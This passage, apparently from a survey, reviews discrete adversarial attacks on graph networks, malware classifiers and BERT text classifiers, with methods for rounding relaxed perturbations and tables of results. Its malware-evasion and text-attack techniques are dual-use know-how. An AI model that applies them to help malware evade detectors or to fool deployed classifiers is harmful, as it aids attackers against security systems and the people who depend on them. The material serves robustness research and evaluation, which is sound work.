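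For the edit that changes the loss by 0.4t − 0.6t², the five slopes are 0.16, −0.08, −0.32, −0.56 and −0.80. Their average is −0.32, so the edit is correctly rejected, though its true effect is −0.2. Sampling at the midpoints 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would have given an average of exactly −0.2.

An attacker could get the same information more directly by holding the surrogate's weights fixed, flipping each of the 64 candidates in turn, and measuring the exact change in loss. AtkSE changes 16 candidates at a time, so it needs only 20 gradient computations per round. But a gradient takes longer to compute than a loss, so this is only modestly faster, and changing several links together introduces a small error.

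Liu and colleagues compared AtkSE with Meta-Self, their strongest baseline, using a budget of 5% of the links. AtkSE lowered the accuracy of a GCN trained on the edited graph to 73.7% on Cora and 71.5% on Polblogs, while Meta-Self lowered it to 75.8% on both. Across four graphs and two types of victim model, AtkSE lowered accuracy by an average of about 1.3 percentage points more than Meta-Self.

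Only part of that came from the better slopes. AtkSE also carries gradients over from earlier rounds and averages them over slightly altered node features, both of which reduce noise. Removing the shortlist and slope averaging raised the victim's accuracy by an average of about 0.8 points, though in one of the eight tests the attack was slightly stronger without them. Removing the carried-over gradients raised accuracy by about 0.9 points. On these graphs, then, correcting the error over a full flip helped about as much as steadying the gradient from one round to the next.

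### Leaving the budget until after training

AtkSE still trains a new surrogate for every edit, so large budgets take a lot of computation. *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, by a different team (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), presents differentiable graph attack (DGA), which optimises all the links together and applies the budget only afterwards.

DGA stores a continuous value for each possible link, starting from the original graph. In each round it adds random noise to these values and draws a sparse graph by keeping the k highest for each node. A differentiable form of top-k could replace this step. DGA then computes the attack loss on the sampled graph and uses the gradient to update the stored values, much as BinarizedAttack updates its hidden values. Instead of retraining the surrogate, DGA gives it a single training step on the sampled graph.

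After the last round, DGA compares the stored values with the original graph. It gives high scores to missing links whose values have risen and existing links whose values have fallen. It then draws edits at random according to these scores, without replacement, until it reaches the budget. It repeats the draw several times and keeps the set with the best attack loss. Each set uses exactly the budget, which Bernoulli sampling does not guarantee, and the same training run can be used for any budget.

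The table gives the accuracy (%) of a GCN trained on the edited graph, at budgets of 1%, 3% and 5% of the links, and the time each attack took at the 5% budget. The figures for DGA are from its simpler version, which ignores how the surrogate's training step depends on the links.

| Graph (accuracy without attack) | DGA | Meta-Self | Time, DGA | Time, Meta-Self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer (71.81) | 68.75, 67.89, 66.91 | 71.48, 69.30, 66.91 | 14 s | 114 s |
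| Cora (83.62) | 79.89, 78.77, 78.07 | 82.08, 78.88, 75.46 | 15 s | 172 s |
| PolBlogs (95.00) | 91.31, 88.45, 87.01 | 85.02, 79.17, 76.40 | 13 s | 225 s |

DGA also used about 1.1 to 1.6 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 18 to 22 for Meta-Self. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe DGA as nearly as strong as the best earlier attacks. That is fair for Citeseer but not for PolBlogs, where Meta-Self lowered accuracy by about ten points more at a 5% budget. Even DICE, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy slightly more than DGA there, to 86.85%. A tester who relied on DGA alone would greatly overestimate the model's robustness on that graph.

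On Cora, DGA was a stronger attack than Meta-Self at a 1% budget but a weaker one at 5%. Raising the budget from 1% to 5% lowered accuracy by another 1.8 points with DGA and 6.6 with Meta-Self. One likely reason is that DGA chooses all its edits from one fixed set of scores, while Meta-Self recalculates its scores after every edit. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the greedy attack falling further behind BinarizedAttack as the budget grew. However, BinarizedAttack compares graphs separately for each number of edits, whereas DGA uses the same scores for all of them.

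## Binary feature vectors: rounding in tests of malware classifiers

Many malware classifiers take a vector of bits as input, with one bit for each property a program may have. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, described Windows programs with 22,761 bits, each recording whether a program contains a particular call to the operating system. Android classifiers often use Drebin features, which record properties such as permissions, components and network addresses. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, used 1,461,078 of them. An evasion test starts from the vector of a malicious program and flips one bit per edit to look for a vector that the classifier labels benign.

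### Adding bits but not removing them

Attackers are usually allowed to add bits but not remove them, because removing a call may break the program, while adding an unused one should do no harm. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest on similar Windows data that allowed only additions, because nobody could check without the source code whether a removal had damaged a program.

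Under this rule, the vector (1, 0, 0) may become (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 1), but never (0, 0, 0). A vector of m bits with r of them set has 2^(m − r) valid versions, including the original.

The rule sets no budget. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that larger changes don't make malware much less useful to an attacker, because the victim never looks at the file's contents. That makes a cap on changes less natural for malware than for images. Testers still find a budget useful for comparing classifiers, since a classifier that withstands ten added bits is harder to evade than one that withstands two.

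### Four ways to choose the bits

Al-Dujaili and colleagues proposed four methods for finding a valid vector with a high loss. They call the number of gradient steps k, but here k is the budget, so T is the number of steps.

Two of the methods relax the bits and use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every entry by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

xⱼ ← clip(xⱼ + ε × sign of the slope for xⱼ).

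The tests used T = 50 steps with ε = 0.02, so an entry whose slope stays positive rises from 0 to exactly 1. Deterministic rounding then sets every bit whose entry is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. Randomised rounding draws a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each entry. An entry of 0.3 exceeds its threshold 30% of the time, so this is Bernoulli sampling with a single draw and no rejection. Both methods restore any original bits that were cleared and keep the new vector only if its loss is higher than the original's.

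Bit gradient ascent (BGA) works on binary vectors throughout. In each step it adds every missing bit whose slope is at least

‖∇L‖₂ / √m,

where ‖∇L‖₂, the gradient's l2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The threshold is therefore the root mean square of all m slopes. BGA can also take back a bit that it added earlier, if that bit's slope is now negative and large enough.

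Bit coordinate ascent (BCA) flips one bit per step, choosing the one predicted to increase the loss most. BGA and BCA both return the highest-loss vector they visited.

Only BCA limits the number of changed bits, because its T steps can add at most T bits. The other three methods enforce only the permitted direction of change, and a single BGA step could add thousands of bits. Keeping only the top k FGSM values afterwards wouldn't easily impose a budget, because sign steps ignore the size of a slope. Every entry with a steadily positive slope ends at 1, so many entries tie in the ranking.

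### A vector of five bits

Suppose a program's vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and each entry contributes separately to the attack loss.

| Bit | Contribution to the loss at value t | Slope at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (already set) | −0.2t | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9t | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6t | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1t | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.4t − 0.6t² | 0.4 |

After 50 FGSM steps, entries 2, 3 and 4 have reached 1 and entry 1 has fallen to 0. Entry 5 rose to about 1/3, where its slope changes sign, and ended at 0.32. BGA's threshold is about 0.53, so it adds only bits 2 and 3.

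| Method | Bits added | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rounding | 2, 3, 4 | 1.6 |
| Randomised rounding, 68% of draws | 2, 3, 4 | 1.6 |
| Randomised rounding, 32% of draws | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.4 |
| BGA | 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| BCA, one step | 2 | 0.9 |
| BCA, two or more steps | 2, 3 | 1.5 |

BCA never reaches bit 4. Its third step adds bit 5, which lowers the loss, and its fourth removes bit 5. It then alternates between these two changes until it runs out of steps.

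The relaxed loss rises by about 1.87, so even deterministic rounding has a discretisation gap of 0.27. Most of that gap comes from entry 1, which the FGSM steps may lower to 0 even though it must be 1 in the final vector. In a real network, where bits interact, the attack would also measure its later slopes at a vector that the rules forbid. Clipping each entry between its original value and 1 would prevent both problems.

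BCA's published formula has a more serious fault, because it also ranks the original bits that the attack may not remove. If bit 1 had a slope of −0.7, BCA would add bit 2 and then select bit 1 for removal. The formula would immediately restore bit 1, leaving the vector unchanged, so every later step would select bit 1 again and BCA would never add bit 3. BGA would not add bit 3 either, because the steeper slope of bit 1 would raise BGA's threshold to 0.605.

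### The 2018 results

Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained one ordinary network and trained several others on vectors edited by each method. They also tested an earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues, which adds bits one at a time to raise the network's benign output. The table gives evasion rates, the percentage of 3,800 malicious test programs that each network labelled benign.

| Training | No attack | Deterministic | Randomised | BGA | BCA | Grosse |
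|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Deterministic | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Randomised | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

The two kinds of rounding work equally well on the ordinary network, where almost every program evades detection, but they differ on some of the others. Randomised rounding is stronger against the network trained with deterministic rounding, and deterministic rounding is stronger against the one trained with BGA, so a tester should run both. Each network resists the method used in its own training, but that is weak evidence of robustness. The network trained with deterministic rounding missed 6.4% of programs under deterministic rounding and 99.2% under Grosse's attack.

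Training with randomised rounding gave the most robust network. Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute this to the randomness, which they say explores more of the valid vectors. Over the course of training, randomised rounding produced about four distinct versions of each malicious program, compared with 2.6 for deterministic rounding and one for BCA. The resulting network also labelled 11.8% of benign programs as malicious, compared with 8.2% for the ordinary network.

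BCA's 41.7% on the ordinary network is surprisingly low, since Grosse's attack also adds one bit at a time and reached 99.7%. If the experiments followed the published formula, BCA may often have stalled on bits it couldn't remove. Later results fit this explanation. *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of BCA that only turns zeros into ones, and it evaded the paper's undefended Android classifier on all 800 malicious apps tested.

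### A search without fractional bits

The robustness from randomised rounding didn't last. Verwer and colleagues developed GRAMS, a greedy search that only visits binary vectors. It flips a batch of permitted bits with the steepest slopes and computes the true loss. If the loss has risen, it keeps the change and doubles the batch size; otherwise it halves it. The search starts with eight bits and stops when flipping a single bit no longer raises the loss.

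They trained new networks with the 2018 methods and attacked them. On the network trained with randomised rounding, the evasion rate was 8.0% under that same attack, 42.4% under the basic GRAMS search, and 63.6% when GRAMS also made random jumps to escape poor solutions. On the network trained with BGA, a version with random restarts reached 90.8% evasion. Like most of the 2018 methods, GRAMS doesn't limit the number of added bits, so these are worst-case figures under the add-only rule.

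The add-only rule also permits a defence that doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. Two contest entries were networks with no negative weights, in which adding a bit can never lower the malicious score. If such a network detects a program, it also detects every valid version of that program. One of these networks missed 5.4% of malicious programs without an attack, and the same share under randomised rounding, BGA and Grosse's attack.

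That guarantee somewhat reduced the network's performance on unedited programs. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, was 0.883, compared with 0.905 for the network trained with GRAMS. The guarantee would also fail if attackers found a way to remove bits.

### Why rounding mattered little in 2019

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, repeated the comparison on Android apps. They used a statistical test to select 500 of about 550,000 Drebin features and attacked an undefended network. Deterministic and randomised rounding both raised the evasion rate from a natural 5.6% to 15.0%, and each changed 7.16 bits on average. They concluded that the choice of rounding made little difference.

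The matching averages suggest that the two methods usually produced the same vectors. Sign steps make this likely, because if an entry's slope keeps the same sign throughout and the steps add up to 1, as they did in 2018, the entry ends at 0 or 1 and both kinds of rounding treat it identically. They can differ only on entries whose slope changes sign, like bit 5 in the example. An undefended network may have few such entries. Adversarial training probably creates more, because it changes the loss around the malicious programs, which would explain why the two kinds of rounding gave different results on some of the trained networks in 2018.

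Podschwadt and Takabi also tested both kinds of rounding on a dataset of 398 apps described by their permissions. Both reached 100%, so the two can't be usefully compared on this dataset.

They suggest that selecting only 500 features limited what the attacks could change, which could explain the low evasion rates. But Grosse's attack evaded the same network on 32.8% of apps with fewer than two changes on average, so at least 17.8% of the apps had a valid evading vector that the rounding attacks missed. The sign steps probably weakened the attacks more than the choice between the two thresholds did. The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of rounding were equivalent in this setting, but it doesn't show that either works well as the last step of an attack.

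BGA did no better than leaving the apps unchanged, although in 2018 it had evaded the ordinary network on nearly every program. Li and colleagues found a similarly large difference on a network they had trained with small perturbations, whose accuracy on malicious apps was 91.5% under BGA but 16.6% under BCA. They suspect gradient masking, in which a defence makes slopes less informative without making the network much harder to fool. BCA recomputes the slopes after adding each bit, which may help when the slopes are accurate only close to the current vector.

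### Rounding in order of size

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi brought the comparison up to date in 2025, using 10,000 Drebin features and attacks with up to 10,000 gradient steps. They object that both standard kinds of rounding ignore how much each feature matters to the classifier. Their alternative, Prioritized Binary Rounding, goes through the following steps:

1. Measure how far each entry has moved from its original value, and discard changes below a small threshold.
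2. Sort the remaining changes from largest to smallest.
3. Round the next entry on the list to a whole bit, in the direction in which it moved.
4. Stop if the classifier now labels the vector benign, and otherwise return to step 3.

Suppose three missing bits have relaxed values of 0.7, 0.45 and 0.4, and the classifier changes its label only if the first two are both set. Deterministic rounding at 0.5 sets only the first and fails. Randomised rounding sets both in 31.5% of draws. The new method sets the first, checks the label, sets the second and stops.

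The candidates are nested sets from one sorted list, as in projective ranking, so the method can't skip a useless bit near the top. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi say that the order also reflects each feature's importance, but their algorithm sorts only by the size of the change and accounts for importance only through the check on the label.

Much of the advantage may come from that check, since the standard methods produce one vector while the new one can test a different vector after every bit. A fairer comparison would use randomised rounding with many draws and keep the best. Still, a tester with access to the classifier can easily run the extra checks, and the new method did better than both standard ones on the output of two different attacks.

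One of these attacks, σ-zero, aims to change few features, and on an undefended network the new rounding preserved almost all of its success. Rounding reduced the success of the other, the Carlini–Wagner attack, by more. This attack minimises the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which favours small fractional changes. For example, ten changes of 0.3 have a squared length of 0.9, less than the 1 for flipping a single bit, but deterministic rounding erases all ten. The attack also stops close to the decision boundary, where a small rounding error can undo its success. With the new rounding, it succeeded on 36.82% of malicious apps against PAD-SMA, compared with 79.64% for σ-zero and 79.90% for PGD, which goes further past the boundary.

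### An attack designed for rounding

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also built their own attack, σ-binary. It adds a penalty to the loss that approximates the number of changed features,

Σ δⱼ² / (δⱼ² + σ),

where δⱼ is the change in entry j and σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.01, a change of 0.01 counts as about 0.01 of a feature, a change of 0.1 as half, and a full change as 0.99. The attack also sets changes below a threshold to zero. It raises this threshold while the relaxed vector evades detection and lowers it otherwise.

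In every iteration, σ-binary uses the new method to round a copy of the relaxed vector, and it saves the binary vector that evades the classifier with the fewest changes so far. The relaxed vector itself stays unrounded, as in BinarizedAttack. Once the loss settles, σ-binary varies its target distance past the decision boundary, because the best relaxed solution may not round to the best binary one.

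Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested it on eight classifiers. KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN add a second detector that looks for edited inputs. AT-rFGSM is the 2018 training method with randomised rounding, and AT-MaxMA trains on a mixture of attacks. PAD-SMA combines a second detector with adversarial training. For each training step, *PAD* (2023) computes three versions of a PGD step and keeps the one that scores best. The table gives, for each classifier, the percentage of malicious apps that evaded it within a given number of changed features and the percentage of benign apps it labelled malicious without an attack.

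| Classifier | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 | No limit | Median changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 3.13 |
| KDE | 93.07 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 5.53 |
| DLA | 91.20 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 4.28 |
| DNN+ | 97.45 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 6.22 |
| ICNN | 94.75 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 10.63 |
| AT-rFGSM | 51.35 | 92.01 | 99.45 | 10 | 6.45 |
| AT-MaxMA | 23.32 | 65.17 | 96.62 | 30 | 9.61 |
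| PAD-SMA | 36.34 | 89.79 | 94.56 | 13 | 10.43 |

A second detector without adversarial training gave almost no protection. The ranking of the best defences depends on the budget. AT-MaxMA was clearly the most robust at 10 and 50 changes, while PAD-SMA was slightly better with no limit. Reporting only the success rate with unlimited changes would hide most of the difference between AT-MaxMA and AT-rFGSM.

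The attacker's objective affected the evasion rate even more than rounding did. When σ-binary's objective left out PAD-SMA's second detector, 3.32% of apps evaded the combined system, compared with 94.56% when it included both parts.

As written, the rounding method can switch bits off as well as on. To enforce the add-only rule, a tester has to either prevent removals before rounding or skip them in the sorted list.

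### From a vector back to a program

A vector can meet the budget and the add-only rule even though no working program matches it. Feature extraction turns a program into a vector, but there may be no way to turn a given combination of bits back into a working program.

One reason is that the bits depend on each other. Li and colleagues point out that the Drebin features for permissions an app uses depend on the permissions it requests and the calls it contains. An attacker can't set those bits directly, but changing a related bit may change them. Other classifiers use short sequences of calls as features, so adding one call can alter several features at once. An attack that treats every bit as a separate edit can therefore produce contradictory vectors. *PAD* sums the gradients of linked features and uses the total to decide whether to change them together.

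A program can also fail even if its features are consistent, because the vector leaves out most of what makes it run. Li and colleagues checked this on ten malicious apps, using an attack that could add and remove features. Eight of the original apps ran in their emulator, and three of those eight no longer ran after the changes. Ten apps are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the result shows that success on vectors can overstate how many working programs would evade the classifier.

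Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe the 2025 contest that DeepTrust won. One track tests classifiers on edited feature vectors, with a limit on the number of changed features, and a separate track tests them on real modified apps.

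## Text: choosing which words to change and what to put there

An attacker who changes words must choose both which words to change and what to replace them with, whereas an attacker who flips bits only chooses which bits, because a bit can change in only one way. BERT, the model behind many text classifiers, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A text of 20 tokens therefore allows about 610,000 single edits and 177 billion pairs of edits. Limiting each position to a shortlist of 50 replacements reduces these counts to 1,000 and 475,000.

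Choosing both a word and its replacement also complicates top-k selection. If an attacker scores all 610,000 edits and takes the top two, both may be replacements for the same word, and only one of them can go into the text.

### Mixtures of words

A text classifier first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. Relaxation replaces the token at a position with probabilities π₁, π₂, … for all the tokens that could stand there. The classifier then receives the average of their embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. If "good" and "fine" each have a probability of 0.5, it receives the midpoint between their vectors. It can compute an output for this mixture, but the mixture isn't a word, so it can't appear in a text.

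Token embeddings are also far apart compared with small perturbations. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured distance as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The median distance from a token in BERT-tiny to its nearest neighbour was 0.106, and even the closest pair was 0.030 apart. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) perturbed embeddings enough to change a model's internal vectors substantially, then replaced each perturbed embedding with the nearest token. This returned the original text on all six tasks.

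Nearest-point rounding can therefore completely erase an attack on embeddings. Most of the attacks below optimise probabilities instead, which at least give every candidate word its own score. The nearest real token is then the most probable one, as with top-1 selection.

### Positions first, then replacements

In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) first chose which words to change, then chose their replacements. Greedy Attack blanks out each word in turn and measures how far this moves the classifier from its original prediction. It selects the k positions where blanking has the most effect. At each of these positions, it tries every word on a fixed list and keeps the most damaging one.

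For a review of 400 words, a list of 500 replacements and a budget of five edits, this takes 400 + 5 × 500 = 2,900 evaluations of the model. Trying every replacement at every position would take 200,000 for the first edit alone. However, the faster method can miss useful positions, because blanking a word measures how much that word affects the prediction, not how much a replacement could. The word "the" hardly affects sentiment, so its position would probably rank low even if replacing it with "worst" would flip the prediction.

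Gumbel Attack trains one network to rank positions and another to rank replacements. For a new text, it replaces the words at the top k positions with the top-ranked word for each, without a search. As with projective ranking for graphs, the trade-off is between speed and strength. Gumbel Attack was the fastest of the methods tested, even with its training time included, but Greedy Attack was stronger against all three classifiers. Changing two words in each IMDB film review lowered a classifier's accuracy by 75% with Greedy Attack and by 25% with Gumbel Attack. On AG News, a collection of news items on four topics, changing five characters with Greedy Attack lowered a character-based classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

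### The Gumbel-softmax

Gumbel Attack gets its name from a method for following gradients through a random choice. Suppose each candidate word j has a score θⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

pⱼ = exp(θⱼ) / (sum of exp(θᵢ) over all candidates i).

To draw a word with these probabilities, an attacker can add random noise to every score and pick the word with the highest total. The noise for word j is gⱼ = −ln(−ln uⱼ), where uⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. As *In-Context Graphical Inference* (2026) sets out, this picks word j with probability exactly pⱼ. But picking the highest total is a hard choice with no useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a soft one,

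πⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / (sum of exp((θᵢ + gᵢ)/T) over all candidates i),

where T is the temperature. If two words have noisy scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a weight of 52.5% at T = 10, 73% at T = 1 and 99.995% at T = 0.1. As T approaches zero, the mixture becomes a single word.

A high temperature gives smooth gradients for mixtures of words that aren't real text, while a low one gives almost real text but very small gradients. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, also got very small gradients with an ordinary softmax. They ran one of their tests with the original word at 42% probability because the derivatives were too small at 99.994%. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026), which uses the Gumbel-softmax to learn programs, reports that stable training needs a careful temperature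 schedule.

### GBDA: optimising a distribution over texts

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019) used the Gumbel-softmax on the input words of translation models. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) later used it to attack text classifiers. Their method, GBDA, stores a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position and samples a token for each position from those scores. A position stays unchanged if the sampled token is the original one, so GBDA doesn't choose which positions to change in a separate step.

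GBDA gives the original token at each position a starting score of 12 or 15 and every other token a score of zero. With BERT's vocabulary, a score of 12 gives the original token a probability of 84%, so a text drawn at the start would differ from the original in about one token in six. GBDA then takes 100 gradient steps, each averaged over ten softened texts. The objective combines a margin loss with two penalties, one for text to which a language model assigns low probability and one for text whose meaning seems to differ from the original's. After the last step, GBDA draws up to 100 discrete texts and stops at the first one that the classifier misclassifies.

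GBDA limits changes only through its penalties, which discourage large changes without ruling them out, so it has no fixed budget k. A tester who needs one would have to count the changed tokens in each draw and reject any draw that exceeds the budget, as Xu and colleagues did for graphs. The penalties still matter for quality. Without the fluency penalty, one altered news item contained the non-word "accessrage".

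Drawn tokens can also change when they are converted to text and split into tokens again. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the attack draws "jui" followed by "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model's tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y", so the classifier receives those tokens instead. This affected about 2% of tokens, and Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after converting each draw to text and tokenizing it again.

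Guo and colleagues report that GBDA lowered BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for BERT-Attack, which replaces words with BERT's own suggestions. (Their tables give the starting accuracy as 95.1%.) The comparison favours GBDA, which had access to the classifier's gradients, while BERT-Attack saw only its outputs. In a more even comparison, they optimised the texts against GPT-2 instead of BERT, then tried up to 1,000 draws on BERT. Accuracy fell to 8.8%, which reduced GBDA's lead over BERT-Attack from 8.1 points to 1.8. GBDA needed about half as many queries to BERT, averaging 107 compared with 213, and used only the predicted labels.

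### TextGrad: separate variables for position and replacement

*TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) restores the budget. A variable zᵢ indicates whether to change position i, and uᵢⱼ indicates whether to put candidate j there. The zᵢ must sum to at most k, so at most k positions change, and the uᵢⱼ at each position must sum to exactly 1, so each position receives only one word. A language model supplies the candidates. TextGrad removes antonyms and word fragments from them, and it changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

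TextGrad relaxes both sets of variables to values between 0 and 1, but it gives the classifier only real texts, never mixtures. In each step, it treats the values as probabilities, draws 20 texts, computes the gradient at each, and updates the relaxed values with the average gradient. This is close to the straight-through gradient, with random rounding and an average over several draws. TextGrad then applies the budget projection to the zᵢ. It projects each position's uᵢⱼ the same way, except that the shift may be up or down, because they must sum to 1.

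Averaging over draws matters partly because a draw that leaves position i unchanged gives no information about which replacement would work there, since the gradient for every uᵢⱼ is multiplied by zᵢ = 0. If a position has a 10% chance of being changed, the chance of learning nothing about its replacements is 90% with one draw and 12% with 20. Hou and colleagues found that 20 draws were enough for good results.

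After 20 steps, TextGrad draws 20 final texts and keeps the most fluent of those that fool the classifier. If none does, it restarts from different values, up to ten times. A draw can exceed the budget, as in the graph attacks, but the published method does not reject such draws.

The table gives the percentage of attacks on BERT that succeeded. GBDA's changes were limited only by its penalties, while every other attack could change at most 25% of the words. SST-2 contains film reviews, and the task in the next three datasets is to identify how two pieces of text relate. "Greedy" searches word by word over the same kind of candidates that TextGrad uses. The second-to-last column shows TextGrad without restarts, and the last shows it without restarts or sampling.

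| Dataset | BERT-Attack | GBDA | Greedy | TextGrad | No restarts | No restarts or sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.4 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 93.5 | 90.3 | 78.3 |
| MNLI | 88.8 | 93.4 | 88.2 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 85.4 |
| RTE | 64.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 | 59.0 |
| QNLI | 63.9 | 63.5 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 65.3 | 55.1 |
| AG News | 62.4 | 70.3 | 60.4 | 74.5 | 68.9 | 54.2 |

TextGrad beat every attack in the table except on AG News, where a search based on Bayesian optimisation was very slightly ahead, at 74.7%. Its lead over the greedy search depends partly on restarts. Without them, TextGrad did worse than the greedy search on QNLI. Removing the sampling as well lowered its score by another 6 to 15 points, which is good evidence that computing gradients on real texts helps.

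Adding small continuous perturbations to the embeddings during training, a common defence, gave little protection against TextGrad. Hou and colleagues tested four such methods on SST-2, and the models' accuracy under attack was 6% to 10%, compared with 6% for an ordinary model. Training on texts edited by TextGrad raised accuracy under attack to 51%, but lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 93% to 80%.

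### MANGO: fixing one token at a time

*Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (Gaiński and Bałazy, 2023) argues that the damage from rounding builds up when an attack fixes all the tokens at once. Suppose a text has two replaceable words, and t₁ and t₂ are the probabilities of their replacements. The attack loss is 1 − (t₁ + t₂ − 1.2)², and the classifier makes a mistake when this exceeds 0.5. Making either replacement alone gives a loss of 0.96, which is enough to fool the classifier, but making both gives only 0.36, which is not.

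| Stage | t₁ | t₂ | Attack loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0 | 0 | −0.44 |
| After relaxed optimisation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Both words fixed at once | 1 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Only the first word fixed | 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| Second word optimised again | 1 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Second word fixed | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

Choosing the more probable word at both positions makes the attack fail, while fixing the first word and adjusting the second makes it succeed with one fewer edit.

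Random draws would also solve this small problem, since 48% of them make exactly one of the two replacements. But if a text had ten such pairs and the attack needed to get all of them right, only about one draw in 1,540 would succeed, and a hundred draws would have a 6% chance of including a success.

MANGO, the attack by Gaiński and Bałazy, applies this idea to whole texts. It relaxes every token and optimises the same objective as GBDA, without the random noise. It then picks the position where the probabilities are most evenly spread, tries up to five candidate tokens there, fixes the best one, and optimises the remaining positions again, repeating until every token is fixed. It starts with the most uncertain position because fixing it is likely to do the most damage, and early in the process many other tokens can still adjust. In a small test on ten reviews, this order worked better than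 starting with the most certain position.

The number of gradient steps starts at 100 and halves every round, so it is below one by the eighth round. Most of the compensation must therefore happen after the first few tokens.

The table shows BERT's accuracy under three attacks with the same objective. The one-step version of MANGO fixes all the tokens together.

| Task (accuracy without attack) | One-step | GBDA | MANGO |
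|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (99.6) | 43.7 | 12.9 | 2.7 |
| IMDB (98.2) | 30.5 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Yelp reviews (99.9) | 35.1 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| MNLI, first text edited (94.7) | 31.6 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| MNLI, second text edited (94.7) | 8.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

On AG News, BERT keeps 43.7% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 2.7% under MANGO, which fixes the tokens differently, so a tester who used only the one-step attack would overestimate BERT's robustness. MANGO also used more computation, about 500 model evaluations per text compared with 100, but more optimisation before rounding probably wouldn't have closed the gap. On nine IMDB reviews, the one-step version reached the best relaxed objective of the three attacks, then lost most of it in rounding. GBDA's relaxed result was worse, but its discretisation gap was much smaller, and MANGO produced the best discrete texts.

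MANGO did worse than GBDA on Yelp, so fixing tokens in turn isn't always better than sampling. Results for GBDA also vary a lot between papers. On AG News, BERT's accuracy under attack was 2.5% in Guo and colleagues' tests and 12.9% in those of Gaiński and Bałazy, who attacked texts from the training set. About 30% of the attacks failed in Hou and colleagues' tests, which used a weight of 200 for the meaning penalty because lower weights produced very poor text on this dataset. Without a hard budget, it's difficult to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of how much change it was allowed.

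### Which conclusions still hold

Networks of logic gates pose a similar problem, since training mixes several possible gates at each position and the finished network must use one. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that adding Gumbel noise during training reduced the discretisation gap. It attributes this to noise favouring solutions that tolerate small changes, which would also explain GBDA's small gap. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) fixed some layers while training continued, much as MANGO fixes tokens, and the gap shrank as it fixed more layers.

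But a small gap doesn't guarantee a good result. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) points out that even if rounding changes nothing, taking the most probable choice at each place may not give the best discrete solution. This supports testing several candidates by their true loss, as TextGrad does with its final draws.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measured how far relaxed results can overstate an attack on text. They generated up to 40 paraphrases for each of 185 sentences and tested FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial news. When they allowed any linear combination of the paraphrases' vectors, they estimated, using a linear approximation, that 97% of the sentences were vulnerable at the largest budgets. The real paraphrases changed FinBERT's classification for only 39%. Part of the difference comes from errors in the approximation,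 and part from having so few paraphrases. The share of sentences whose classification changed was 11% with four paraphrases per sentence and 31% with 25, so it might well have risen further with a larger set.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise found that an optimised embedding lost its effect when replaced with real tokens.

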